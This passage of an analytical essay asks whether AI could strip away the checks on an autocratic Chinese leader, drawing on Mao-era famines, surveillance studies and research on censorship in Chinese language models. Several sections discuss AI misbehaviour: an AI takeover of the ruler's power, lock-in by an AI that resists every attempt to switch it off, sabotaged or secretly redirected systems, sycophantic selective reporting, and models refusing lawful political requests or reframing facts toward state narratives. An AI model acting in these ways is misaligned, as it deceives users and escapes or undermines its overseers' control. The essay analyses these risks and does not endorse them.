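Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first among the groups he fears could misuse AI to gain power, because China combines strong AI with autocratic government and high-tech surveillance. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may even be the default outcome there. His company competes with Chinese developers, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but his list also includes AI companies and democracies with strong AI. He ranks democracies second because AI tools need so few operators that a government could use them to get around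 the safeguards that stop it from turning its army on its own people.

### Colleagues who might conspire

A plot against the leader would have to come from a small and well-known group. Even counting senior officers and officials outside the Central Committee, there might be 5,000 plausible plotters. People speak roughly 16,000 words a day, and today's language models could read a day's worth of the whole group's speech overnight. The same work would take more than 600 full-time human readers, any of whom might sell what they learned or join the plot.

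Leaders now rely on informants to monitor other leaders. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies the Chinese elite, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that nobody knows exactly why Xi trusts Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang so completely. Shih thinks one reason is almost certainly that Ding passed on information about other leaders when he and Xi worked in Shanghai. Such informants have their own ambitions, a problem that a leader might hope to avoid by using software instead.

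Plotters' conversations are harder to record than to analyze, because careful plotters leave their phones behind and talk outdoors. Aschenbrenner imagines AI that could assess everyone's loyalty through near-perfect lie detection, but no lie detection that reliable exists.

A warning also doesn't help a leader whose guards have joined the plot. In 1976, one of the three main plotters commanded the leadership's bodyguards. To remove this check, AI would have to warn the leader directly and also operate weapons that only he could command.

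### Crowds and cameras

The best evidence on AI and protest in China comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, which compares records of local unrest with police purchases of facial-recognition software. The data in an earlier version covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and 1,095 firms that had won police contracts, according to *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre.

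After an episode of unrest, local police bought more of the software and more high-resolution cameras. Because police buy these where they expect trouble, comparing places with more and less AI would be misleading. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which police cannot control. Weather that usually brought people out led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI. Software bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference.

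Police forces that bought facial recognition software later hired fewer officers and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs. The software was therefore already reducing the number of people who had to be willing to confront a crowd.

The government's fear of protest also benefited the software firms and helped pay for better AI. Within two years of its first contract from police in an area with recent unrest, a firm was producing about 49% more software products, many of them for ordinary businesses. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting.

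Beraja and colleagues do not believe that China's stability depends mainly on AI. In addition, they measure unrest using news reports, which the authorities may suppress along with the protests.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, point out that the China Dissent Monitor, which tracks protests, has recorded a growing number even as surveillance has spread. Cameras may still prevent some protests while a weaker economy causes others. Many protests are about unpaid wages, seized land or demolished homes, and a leader can tolerate those.

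Chinese authorities have used AI against the public most heavily in Xinjiang. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, phones and home visits and flags people as suspicious. According to a leaked bulletin, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to camps. But the platform only produced the list, and thousands of people still had to make the arrests and guard the camps.

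*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared this platform with five systems in other countries, including number-plate readers in the United States and facial-recognition vans in Britain. It found some of the same dangerous features in democracies and autocracies, such as pooled government data and staff who did not follow the rules on human oversight.

Simpler software can also keep people off the streets. In 2022 officials in Henan province turned the Covid health codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. The news caused national outrage, and the party punished the officials. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that misuse like this fed the anger behind the protests against zero-Covid that November. Surveillance designed to track individuals could not contain crowds protesting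 a shared grievance in several cities at once, but it did help the police find some of the protesters afterwards.

Amodei also worries that AI could remove people's wish to protest. A personal AI assistant that had known someone for years could gradually change their opinions, and he thinks much more powerful models could effectively brainwash many people. Some users already form intense attachments to chatbots, but making a whole country loyal to a leader would be much harder than making one person dependent on a chatbot.

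### A state that can do without its people

Mao retreated from the Great Leap partly because starving villagers could not go on feeding the cities. Any government that depends on its people's work has some reason to keep them alive and healthy. If AI and robots did the work, the government would lose that reason, and the people could no longer threaten to strike. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an article in Georgetown University's security studies journal, argues that replacing human labour would concentrate wealth and make society less able to resist.

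Governments funded by oil revenue are a partial precedent because they depend less on taxes. Many of them have ignored public opinion for decades, but most have not killed their citizens in large numbers. If a government no longer needed workers, that would not give it a motive to harm them, but it would lose less by doing so.

This check would disappear only if machines supplied nearly everything the state needs, including food, electricity and spare parts. In 2025 Patel expected AI to be able to do most white-collar work, which he put at 40% of the economy, within five years. Farms, mines and building sites would still need workers. As of 2026, China's government depends on hundreds of millions of workers, and mass unemployment before full automation could give them time and motive to protest.

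### The leader's death

In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi telling Vladimir Putin that people might live to 150 this century. AI may speed up medical research, but no treatment available today would give Xi, at 73, another fifty years.

A leader could also try to make his programme outlive him. Mao chose Hua Guofeng to continue his work, but Hua had Mao's widow arrested within a month of Mao's death. Software need not change after a leader dies, because engineers can copy it exactly and check the copies against the original. If an AI system controlled the weapons and followed a dead leader's instructions, his successors could not simply drop his doctrine. This lock-in would require AI that could defeat every human attempt to switch it off or alter it, and no such system exists.

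### Starting a disaster and stopping one

Removing the checks that officers and colleagues provide would make a disaster easier to start, because they can refuse to begin one. Crowds, economic exhaustion and the leader's death mostly matter later, once people can see the harm, so removing those checks would make a disaster harder to stop.

The Mao-era record suggests that the bigger worry is that AI could make a disastrous policy harder to stop. By 1958 Mao had broken his colleagues' resistance without any new technology, so AI could hardly have made the Great Leap Forward easier to start, but it might have let him continue it longer. By the official death rates, which are probably too low, a second year like 1960 would have killed almost 10 million more people and raised the famine's total toll by more than 60%.

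Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, recalls that almost everyone who kept a diary during the Cultural Revolution, including his own parents, either burned it or saw it used as evidence against them. The party line changed constantly, so a loyal thought from one year could look like treason the next. He expects that many people in a future campaign of this kind will be unable to destroy their records, because much of what they have written will be on computers they do not control.

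In his view, the Cultural Revolution ended because people became exhausted by constantly proving their loyalty, and because Mao died. He fears that with AI, neither might happen next time. Denunciation meetings took up much of people's time, and informers lost their enthusiasm. AI could compare everyone's words with the latest party line every day without needing people's time or enthusiasm. People could also have AI write their declarations of loyalty, which would make the campaign less exhausting and so easier to sustain.

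Mao's death probably did more than popular exhaustion to end the campaigns. Many people had lost faith in the Cultural Revolution by the end of 1971, yet its campaigns went on until Mao died. AI that kept a tired population obedient would therefore matter less than AI that kept the leader alive or enforced his wishes after he died.

Aschenbrenner fears lock-in because it would prevent correction. In *Situational Awareness*, he says he supports democracy because he does not know what the right values are, so he wants societies to be able to discover their mistakes. A locked-in ruler who was not especially cruel could still do great harm by being wrong about something important.

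### Whether the AI would obey

A leader who replaced his army with AI would be taking a risk, because nobody can yet guarantee that advanced AI will do what its owner wants. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that a person who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for a disloyal system to take that power for itself. That person would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it.

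This might make a cautious leader hold back. But rulers have always had to trust armed men who could kill them, and a leader who had just purged his generals might think the machines were safer. If he were wrong and the AI took power, ordinary people might be no better off than they were under him.

AI might also become a check if developers trained it to refuse orders to commit atrocities. Every copy of the model would then refuse, whereas Deng only had to replace one general who refused. Anthropic gives its models a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons. In China, though, the party ultimately decides what models may refuse.

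The leader would also have to worry about the people who build and run the AI. They could secretly make it loyal to someone else, sabotage it or threaten to stop maintaining it. Xi has already had to purge the officers in charge of his nuclear missiles, so he knows he can't control a weapon without controlling the people who operate it. He could divide the work among rival teams who watched one another, as dictators have long done with their security services. If AI learned to maintain itself, he would need fewer engineers, but that would leave fewer people who could tell him what it was doing.

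Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that governments which build autonomous AI into their basic functions introduce a form of power they cannot hold to account, and that authoritarian states are as vulnerable to this as democracies. If he is right, the leader might remove the old checks and then find that he was no longer in charge.

### The party's brakes

Shih thinks the party is too worried about its own power to let AI develop unchecked. He cites a speech at Davos in which Ding Xuexiang said China should invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing where the brakes were. According to Shih, the party fears that somebody, perhaps one of its own members, will use AI to take its power. He expects the party to place people in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI, with the job of stopping the AI if necessary.

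The Chinese government already requires large platforms to register algorithms that could influence public opinion and to report changes to them, under rules that took effect in 2022. Shih told Patel he was almost certain that somebody at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, could shut its systems down, because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can do this. The team might do so if, for example, an AI started producing material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could remove it.

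The party is also enthusiastic about AI. After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, Xi met its founder, and the government encouraged companies to adopt its models. Shih expects China to continue developing the technology, and the party to keep people in a position to interrupt it.

If an AI system still needs human approval, the people who give it can delay or refuse, which could slow the removal of the other checks. Officials who fear that a rival will take over the AI also have a reason to oppose putting it under one man's sole control.

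But the brakes are meant to protect the party from AI, and would not necessarily constrain the party's leader. Shih expected Ding to oversee AI, and Ding owes his position to Xi. After the purges of the last few years, it is hard to name anyone who could deny Xi control of AI.

### False alarms and blind spots

Surveillance can also make a government less secure. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that with any system for predicting disloyalty, rulers must choose between flagging people too readily, which punishes the innocent and makes new enemies, and being more cautious, which misses real enemies.

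Because active dissidents are rare, even an accurate system would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a real threat, and a system that is right 99% of the time scans a million people. It would catch 99 of the 100 threats but also flag 9,999 innocent people, so only about one in a hundred of those flagged would be a threat.

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic, but better AI could make the system more accurate. If it were right 99.99% of the time, it would flag only about 100 innocent people along with the 100 threats.

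The arithmetic also leaves the leader's colleagues less protected than the public. If 1% of 5,000 senior officials were plotting, the original system would flag about 50 plotters and 50 innocent officials. A leader who has already purged dozens of generals might accept that error rate, and the government accepted a far worse one in Xinjiang.

Fear also leaves AI censors with fewer honest examples to learn from, because people who expect punishment stop writing what they think. *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a study of Chinese censorship which found that AI censors became less accurate where there had already been more censorship and repression. Accuracy fell most during crises, when the government most needs to know what people think. But a leader who doesn't know what his people think can still stay in power if they are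 too frightened to act together.

Carrozza and colleagues add that constant surveillance may reduce trust in the government and so create some of the discontent it is meant to control. They conclude that AI has neither given established autocracies total control nor weakened them. That conclusion seems right for the technology of 2026, which still leaves enforcement to people, but it is a poor guide to AI that could also do the enforcing.

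### Whether a secure ruler would kill fewer people

A ruler nobody can overthrow may have less reason to kill. Mao started the Cultural Revolution partly because he saw Liu Shaoqi as a threat. If AI had protected his position and reputation, he might have left Liu alone. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a ruler who expects to stay in power has a reason to let his subjects prosper, since he can tax them for years, while one who expects to fall takes what he can at once.

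But Olson's ruler looks after his subjects because he lives on their work, and AI could end that dependence. A secure ruler can also believe in a disastrous doctrine. Mao was probably never more secure than in early 1958, and he used that security to launch the Great Leap Forward. Security might therefore make another Cultural Revolution less likely without preventing another Great Leap Forward, and the original Leap killed far more people than the Cultural Revolution did.

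## Whether AI would prevent the mistakes

An unchecked ruler with AI is less dangerous if the AI would keep him from starting another Great Leap Forward. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum wants America to stay ahead in AI but thinks a Chinese economy planned by superintelligence would probably avoid such catastrophic blunders. Central planners have usually done worse than markets because no office could collect and use everything that millions of farmers, factory managers and shoppers knew, but a superintelligence might be able to.

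Someone else on LessWrong found it hard to imagine Mao's officials getting a computer to calculate that peasants could live on 500 calories a day, unless the officials were trying to get the wrong answer.

### What better measurement can fix

China has already used machines to get around officials who report false figures. It automated its air-pollution monitors city by city. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) made 654 comparisons of the readings just before and just after the switch. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of dust and soot, immediately rose by 35% and stayed there. The air had not changed, so the earlier figures must have been too low. People also began searching online for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the false readings had kept them from protecting themselves. Under-reporting was worse in poorer cities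 and in those with dirtier air, where people most needed accurate figures.

Satellites can already estimate how much grain is growing in a field, so no county could now claim ten times its real harvest for long. AI could extend this kind of check to almost anything a satellite or camera can see.

AI could also predict a policy's effects before anyone tried it. But China's leaders did not need superintelligence in August 1958 to predict what would happen to a ripe crop if the people who should harvest it were making iron instead.

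Finally, AI might make China so rich that its leaders would have no reason to take from the poor. Mao took grain from hungry villages to feed the cities and pay for machinery. Another LessWrong user remarked that with an obedient AI, Mao could have reached communism through a very different kind of Great Leap.

An AI adviser might ease the choice dictators have long faced between loyal subordinates and competent ones. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, describes a theory in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. A dictator who has repressed his opponents has more to lose if he falls, so he chooses loyalty over competence, and his subordinates' poor advice makes a serious mistake more likely. But an AI that could not take his job could be competent without threatening him.

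### What officials and citizens still hide

Automatic monitors work when the government wants to measure something physical and local officials cannot reach the instrument. But officials can still mislead their superiors in other ways. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace point out that China built an online disease-reporting system after the 2003 SARS epidemic, but local officials in Wuhan did not use it when a new virus appeared there.

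Xi credited his campaign against rural poverty partly to big data and AI. Some officials moved poor villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics, and the villagers later fell back into poverty. A sensor would not have caught this, because the families really had moved. Xi later questioned the use of uniform numerical targets.

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect AI systems to inherit such distortions. Local officials report fewer incidents when Beijing demands stability and more threats when it demands vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software exaggerate how reliable it is. The results look precise, so leaders may "mistake measurement for knowledge".

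Citizens also hide things from their rulers. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, explains that rulers want to know what people are angry about but also want to stop angry people from finding one another. If rulers punish people for complaining, they stop hearing complaints. Some authoritarian governments therefore run opinion polls that only officials may read.

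The political scientist Eddie Yang calls the resulting shortage of honest training data the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. He tested it on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, using a model that a Chinese company had built to detect politically sensitive posts. According to Farrell, adding more self-censored posts barely improved the model, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly.

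In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026), an exiled Hong Kong activist, doubts that foreign posts can fill the gap. He says that people inside China use puns and code words that rarely appear abroad. He advises dissidents on foreign sites to write plainly so that censors cannot learn the code from them.

Eddie Yang tested a censorship filter, but the language models of 2026 were trained on far more text from abroad, so they may be better at inferring what people leave unsaid. A reader of Farrell's article also objected that the party has ruled since 1949 without good data on public opinion. That is true, but the party also stayed in power through the famine, and a government can know enough to survive without knowing that its policies are killing people.

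Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that AI could make a ruler more deluded. His beliefs determine what the system searches for, and its results then seem to confirm those beliefs. Suppose the police train a model on arrest records to find likely dissidents. If they have mostly arrested members of one minority, the model will flag more of that minority, the police will arrest them, and the new arrests will make the model look accurate. In a democracy, the people it flags can protest or sue.

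Farrell later called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims", and the essay predates ChatGPT's release. A modern model could generate a warning that the arrest records reflect police prejudice, if its owners allowed it.

Another danger is that copies of one central AI system would share its errors. One participant in the forum discussion expects an AI-run economy to consist of such copies, because they would not waste effort on conflicting aims. In 1959 the leaders of Guangdong and Jilin sent away less grain than Beijing wanted, and fewer of their people died. Identical planners in every province would not have differed in this way.

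### 1958 to 1960 with an accurate adviser

Suppose that Mao had had an AI adviser that measured every field, forecast the effects of every order and always told him the truth.

| Date | What Mao had | What the adviser could have added |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | Plans for communes and a doubling of steel output | A forecast that crops would rot and much of the metal would be useless |
| Autumn 1958 | Wildly inflated harvest figures and the first news of deaths | The true size of the harvest |
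| April 1959 | A report that 25 million people had nothing to eat | A forecast of how long the shortage would last |
| July 1959 | Peng Dehuai's letter | An estimate of the next harvest |
| October 1959 | Claims that peasants were hiding grain | Evidence that the grain did not exist, and a list of villages that the quotas would starve |
| Early 1960 | Patchy reports of deaths | A daily count |

If Mao had acted on this advice, he could have saved millions of people. Meng and colleagues attribute 32% to 43% of the excess deaths to quotas that did not adjust to the harvest. If that share held nationwide, adjusting the quotas alone would have saved between 6 million and 14 million people. The 4.2 million tons of grain China exported in 1959 could have fed 21 million people for a year, at 200 kg each.

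Whether he would have acted depends on what kind of ruler he was.

An AI adviser would help most if the ruler did not know what was happening. Mao's doctor doubted that Mao knew, and Mao seemed shaken when reports of mass death in Xinyang reached him in October 1960. If he had seen such reports in January, the retreat from the Great Leap Forward might have begun months earlier.

Judging by his published manuscripts, Mao knew by the spring of 1959 that people were hungry, but he thought the food existed. In February he had circulated a report by Zhao Ziyang, then an official in Guangdong, which claimed that villagers were hiding grain, and he concluded that this was happening across the country. On 17 April he had a report on 25.17 million people without food sent urgently to the leaders of 15 provinces, but he described the shortage as a temporary emergency of about two months.

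An AI could have disproved this by measuring the fields. It would also have had no career or faction, so Mao would have had less reason to see its advice as a plot. But engineers would have had to build it, and Mao, who took Peng's private letter as an attack, might well have suspected them.

Mao might also have trusted his own judgement more than an AI's. ChinaTalk's *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, an interview with the political scientist Tyler Jost, discusses how leaders who have won against the odds come to rely on their instincts. Stalin had pressed Mao to make a deal with the Nationalists, but Mao refused and went on to win the civil war.

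The end of zero-Covid was a modern version of this test. The government had the Fudan University forecast, with its advice on vaccines and drugs, for about seven months but still reopened the country unprepared.

**A ruler may know about the deaths and accept them.** Dikötter quotes Mao telling a meeting in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. The historian Anthony Garnaut and others reply that Mao was speaking figuratively about cutting the number of industrial projects. Another LessWrong user has argued that communist governments starved peasants on purpose, because people who could feed themselves were hard to control. An accurate adviser would make such a ruler more effective, since it could work out how much grain he could take before the villages became unable to plant the next crop.

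Mao does not fit this description well. He condemned officials for working peasants to death in 1958, and he changed course in 1960. But he put other goals ahead of feeding people. China sent free grain to Romania and Albania in 1960, according to *China’s AI Hype Echoes Mao’s ‘Satellite’ Era*, an opinion piece in The Daily Economy. The piece claims that Mao did so because he refused to believe there was a shortage, but it gives no evidence of what he believed.

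In 1959 Mao seems to have known about the hunger but not believed how serious it was. An accurate AI adviser would probably have shortened the famine. It is less likely that the adviser would have prevented it, because by the time of the Lushan Conference Mao had already heard much of what it would have told him.

### What Chinese models leave out

The adviser in this experiment always tells the truth, but Chinese law restricts what the models the public uses can say. Rules in force since August 2023 require them to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. Between April and July that year, the regulator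 also ran an enforcement campaign, during which AI companies changed their data sources and strengthened their filters.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the others refused less than 3% of the time. The gap was much smaller for less sensitive subjects. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

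Three of those four Chinese models date from 2023, but newer ones show a similar pattern. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful political activity, in versions that differed only in the place names and the word for the government. Chinese models refused 86% of the requests when they were set in China and 24% when they were set in a foreign country. Kimi, for example, offered a plan for organising a petition in Canada but would not help with the same petition in China. American models also refused requests about China more often, but the gap was much smaller (23%, against none for the foreign country).

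The Chinese models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. This could hurt the party, because criticism can show leaders where a policy is failing. Research on Chinese social media has found that censors often left criticism online and concentrated on posts that might lead people to organise. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that the models give the government a less informative filter. Three of the models can make a finer distinction, as they correctly classified 95% of the harmless criticism when the researchers asked them to label it.

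A refusal at least shows the user that something is missing. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on politically sensitive pictures and subjects. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, outright refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6% of answers, while answers that promoted the official story rose from 4.8% to 33.0%. In one case, a model described the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a military parade.

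The models were small, and the generations differed in size and design, so political training may not explain the whole change. The overall difference between Chinese and foreign models was not statistically significant after Yang and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

Buying a foreign model would only partly solve the problem. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) found text matching Chinese state media in 1.64% of the documents in a large Chinese-language training set, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Further training an American model on just 6,400 state-scripted news articles made its answers about China's government more favourable almost 80% of the time. Commercial American models also gave more favourable answers about China's leaders in Chinese than in English. A leader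 who consulted such a model might mistake his own propaganda for independent advice.

### Whether it would tell the leader that the doctrine is failing

The Chinese government could lawfully build an uncensored model for its own use, because the 2023 rules cover only services offered to the public. Similarly, since 1949 the Xinhua news agency has produced confidential bulletins for senior officials, with reports that newspapers could not print. But the bulletins depended on people who were willing to write the truth, and the Xinhua reporter who saw bodies in the ditches in 1959 kept quiet.

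Although an AI model would not fear losing its job, the engineers training it might fear losing theirs. They would have to decide which answers to reward when someone asked whether the leader's theory was wrong. Few would want to explain to an inspector why they had rewarded "yes", so they might train the model not to criticize the theory.

Party leaders might settle for a model that reports facts accurately but explains their causes in line with Party doctrine. Mao did something similar in October 1960, when he accepted the reports of deaths in Xinyang but blamed counter-revolutionaries. A model trained to treat collective farming as correct could count every death in the province and still attribute the deaths to sabotage. It would then recommend arrests instead of lower grain quotas.

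There is some evidence that a model's reasoning can contain information that its answer leaves out. DeepSeek's reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, found that the reasoning and the final answer differed most on politically sensitive prompts, especially those about the Chinese government or mobilising people. A leader who wanted to check for such omissions could do so if he had access to the reasoning.

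Even without political training, a model might tell him what he wanted to hear. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement. Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* quotes a Stanford researcher who describes chatbots "dismissing counterevidence" when users have delusions. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* reports that researchers at MIT and the University of Washington have proved that a flattering chatbot can mislead even a perfectly rational user, and that fact-checking does not fully solve the problem.

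Fact-checking is not enough because a flatterer can mislead by choosing which true things to mention. Suppose a leader thinks there is an even chance that his policy is working. Ten provinces send honest reports, four good and six bad. A good report is twice as likely if the policy is working, and a bad one is twice as likely if it is failing. If he sees all ten, he should lower his estimate to 20%. If his AI adviser shows him only the four good ones and he does not realise that any are missing, he will raise his estimate to 94%.

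An ordinary user can ask a friend instead of a chatbot, but a ruler whose officials fear him has fewer people to ask, and he can have the model retrained if he dislikes its answers. AI could therefore be a great help to a ruler who wants to hear bad news, but it could also give a ruler who doesn't a more convincing way to avoid it.

### Harm that is not a mistake

Better information could prevent some persecution, because persecutors often believe false things. There was no uprising in Daoxian and no plot run from Taiwan in Guangxi, and the secret Mongol party that victims in Inner Mongolia confessed to joining did not exist. An honest AI might have told Beijing this before the killing spread, although some of the officials probably did not care whether the stories were true.

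Accurate information does not help when leaders intend the harm. Officials in Xinjiang detained people for praying or for having relatives abroad, and many of the detainees did pray or have relatives abroad. Better data would have helped the police find more of them. It would also have helped the officials who used class labels to choose their victims in 1967. Zhou Qun, the teacher who survived the limestone pit in Daoxian, really was the daughter of a policeman under the old government.

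## How much the record should change an estimate

China has had two catastrophes in the 77 years since 1949, a rate of 2.6% a year. Both began during Mao's 27 years in power, a rate of 7.4% a year for that period. China has had none in the 50 years since he died. Its own history provides little else for estimating the hazard rate.

If catastrophes begin at random at a constant yearly rate r, the chance of getting through t years without one is e^(−rt).

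| Yearly rate | Chance of 50 years without a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 7.4% (Mao's years) | 2.5% |
| 6% | 5% |
| 2.6% (all 77 years) | 27% |
| 2% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 78% |

Statisticians conventionally reject a rate if it would produce a record this quiet less than 5% of the time. This test excludes the rate under Mao, but not a rate just under 6% a year, which would mean a new catastrophe about every 17 years.

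Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the annual risk of catastrophe stayed at Mao's rate after 1976 or fell to 0.5% should give the first possibility only a 3% chance after 50 quiet years. If the two equally likely rates were instead 2% and 0.5%, they should still give the higher one about a one-in-three chance. The calm since 1976 is therefore good evidence that the risk did not stay at Mao's rate, but poor evidence about whether to expect a catastrophe every 50 years or every 200.

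The danger might also have been 2.6% all along, with bad luck under Mao and good luck since. In that case, the chance that both catastrophes would fall in his 27 years was about 12%, which is low but not negligible. The argument that Mao made the difference depends more on the history of how he broke his colleagues' resistance than on these statistics.

A stricter count would leave out the years when a disaster was already under way, about 14 of Mao's 27. That would raise the rate under Mao to about 15% and the overall rate to 3.2%.

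### Whether two disasters count as two

The formula assumes that one catastrophe does not affect the chance of another, but the two under Mao were closely connected. The Cultural Revolution grew partly out of the quarrels over the Great Leap, and without the famine Mao might never have launched it. Counting the two as a single event halves the rates, to 1.3% a year overall and 3.7% under Mao.

Another approach is to count leaders instead of years. One of China's six top leaders since 1949 has presided over a catastrophe. If each leader were an independent draw, the 95% confidence interval for the share of leaders who preside over a catastrophe would run from under 1% to 64%.

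The count also leaves out the killings that accompanied the founding of the People's Republic. Tufts University's *China: The People's War of Liberation and CCP Consolidation* describes two overlapping campaigns. In land reform, from 1947 to 1952, party work teams sorted villagers into classes and organised public meetings against landlords, and these meetings sometimes ended in killings. In the campaign against counter-revolutionaries, which began in 1950, Mao gave each province a quota of people to kill. Estimates for the two together range from 1 million to 5 million deaths, and the study uses 3.5 million as a rough figure.

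Adding these killings as a third catastrophe raises the rate to 3.9% a year overall and 11% a year under Mao. It also makes chance a less plausible explanation for the difference between his years and the rest, because if the timing were random, the probability that all three would fall under his rule would be only about 4%.

But this third case is a poor fit for the argument about personal rule. Ian Johnson writes in ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* that Mao was only first among equals until January 1958. The killings of the early 1950s therefore happened under something closer to collective leadership, and most leaders supported them. In May 1951, when local officials were exceeding their quotas, Mao himself called a conference to slow the executions.

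Someone forecasting China's next twenty years can reasonably give these killings less weight. The party had just won a civil war, was fighting another war in Korea, and was destroying the people it had defeated. It has now ruled for 77 years and has no such enemy at home. But the killings show that leaders who agree with one another can also cause a catastrophe.

### A model with two kinds of leader

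A single rate for all of China's history combines leaders whose colleagues could stop them with leaders whose colleagues could not. The question that matters for AI is how the risk changes if a leader's colleagues can no longer stop him. Only as an illustration, suppose the hazard rate for a catastrophe is 7.4% a year under an unchecked leader and 0.5% under a checked one, and that either leader stays in power for 20 years. The chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is then 77% under the unchecked leader and 10% under the checked one.

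Nobody knows which kind of leader China will have, so the model averages the risks under the two kinds, weighted by how likely each is. If the chance of an unchecked leader is 10%, the overall risk is about 16%. If AI and the loss of other constraints raise that chance to 50%, the overall risk rises to about 43%.

Only the 7.4% comes from data, and those data are two connected events under one man. The 0.5%, 10% and 50% are guesses, and other guesses would change the results a good deal. Although it is small, the 0.5% accounts for more than half of the 16%.

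| Unchecked rate | Checked rate | Risk if 10% chance of unchecked leader | Risk if 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | 0.5% | 16% | 43% |
| 3.7% | 0.5% | 14% | 31% |
| 7.4% | 0.1% | 10% | 40% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 4% | 10% |

The second row suits someone who leaves out the famine, believing that a rich China could not repeat it. It also roughly suits someone who counts Deng (until 1992) and Xi as unchecked leaders too, because adding their 28 years to Mao's lowers the rate under unchecked leaders to 3.6%. The last row suits someone who thinks Mao was an unusually dangerous man whose record is weak evidence about other dictators.

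In every row, raising the chance of an unchecked leader from 10% to 50% multiplies the risk by between two and four. This result is more robust than any of the percentages, but it follows largely from the assumption that unchecked leaders are several times more dangerous.

The model also holds both rates fixed, although AI could change them, and it treats a disaster that kills 1 million people the same as one that kills 50 million.

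### Other communist states

Five other communist states provide a larger reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a probability. Some of their disasters clearly pass the threshold of one million deaths and were caused largely by governments. Others are arguable because the death toll is uncertain or because war, drought or the loss of foreign aid also played a large part.

| State | Years of communist rule | Clear catastrophes | Arguable catastrophes |
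|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 74 | Famine of 1932–33 | Famines of 1921–22 and 1946–47; the Terror of 1937–38 |
| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge | 4 | Killings and hunger of 1975–79 | None |
| North Korea | 78 | None | Famine of the 1990s |
| Vietnam (the north from 1954) | 72 | None, apart from wars | None |
| Cuba | 67 | None | None |

This comes to two clear catastrophes in 295 years, or 0.7% a year. Counting all the arguable ones raises the total to six, or 2% a year. Both rates are below China's. Including Eastern Europe, where eight communist governments each ruled for about forty years without a catastrophe, would lower them further.

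Communist rule alone does not usually lead to mass death. Stéphane Courtois, the leading scholar behind the 1997 French study *The Black Book of Communism*, asserted that communism inevitably carries the seeds of terror and mass murder. Some of the book's contributors attacked him for this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Black Book' Tallies Death, Fear, Repression*. The histories of Vietnam and Cuba support the critics.

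Personal rule matches the disasters better. The two clear catastrophes happened under Stalin and Pol Pot, whom no colleague could overrule. After Stalin died in 1953, the Soviet Union lasted another 38 years without a catastrophe, a record similar to China's since Mao. Vietnam's party has mostly ruled through a group of leaders.

But many unchecked communist rulers never caused a catastrophe, including Fidel Castro, who ruled Cuba for 47 years. Stalin, Pol Pot, Castro and the three Kims of North Korea ruled without effective checks for a total of about 143 years, with two clear catastrophes and three arguable ones. That is a rate of 1.4% a year counting only the clear cases, or 3.5% counting all five, so Mao's 7.4% looks high even for a communist dictator. Adding Mao's years and his two disasters to the clear cases gives about 2.4% a year. With that as the unchecked rate, the model's 16%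 and 43% fall to 12% and 24%.

Population size distorts these comparisons because a very large country reaches the threshold more easily. Johnson points out that if Mao had led Thailand, nobody would rank him among the century's worst killers by number of deaths. A million deaths is about one in 1,400 people in China today, but nearly one in ten in Cuba. If Cuba had lost the same share of its people as China lost in the famine, fewer than 600,000 people would have died, and the disaster would not appear in the table. Cuba's clean record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

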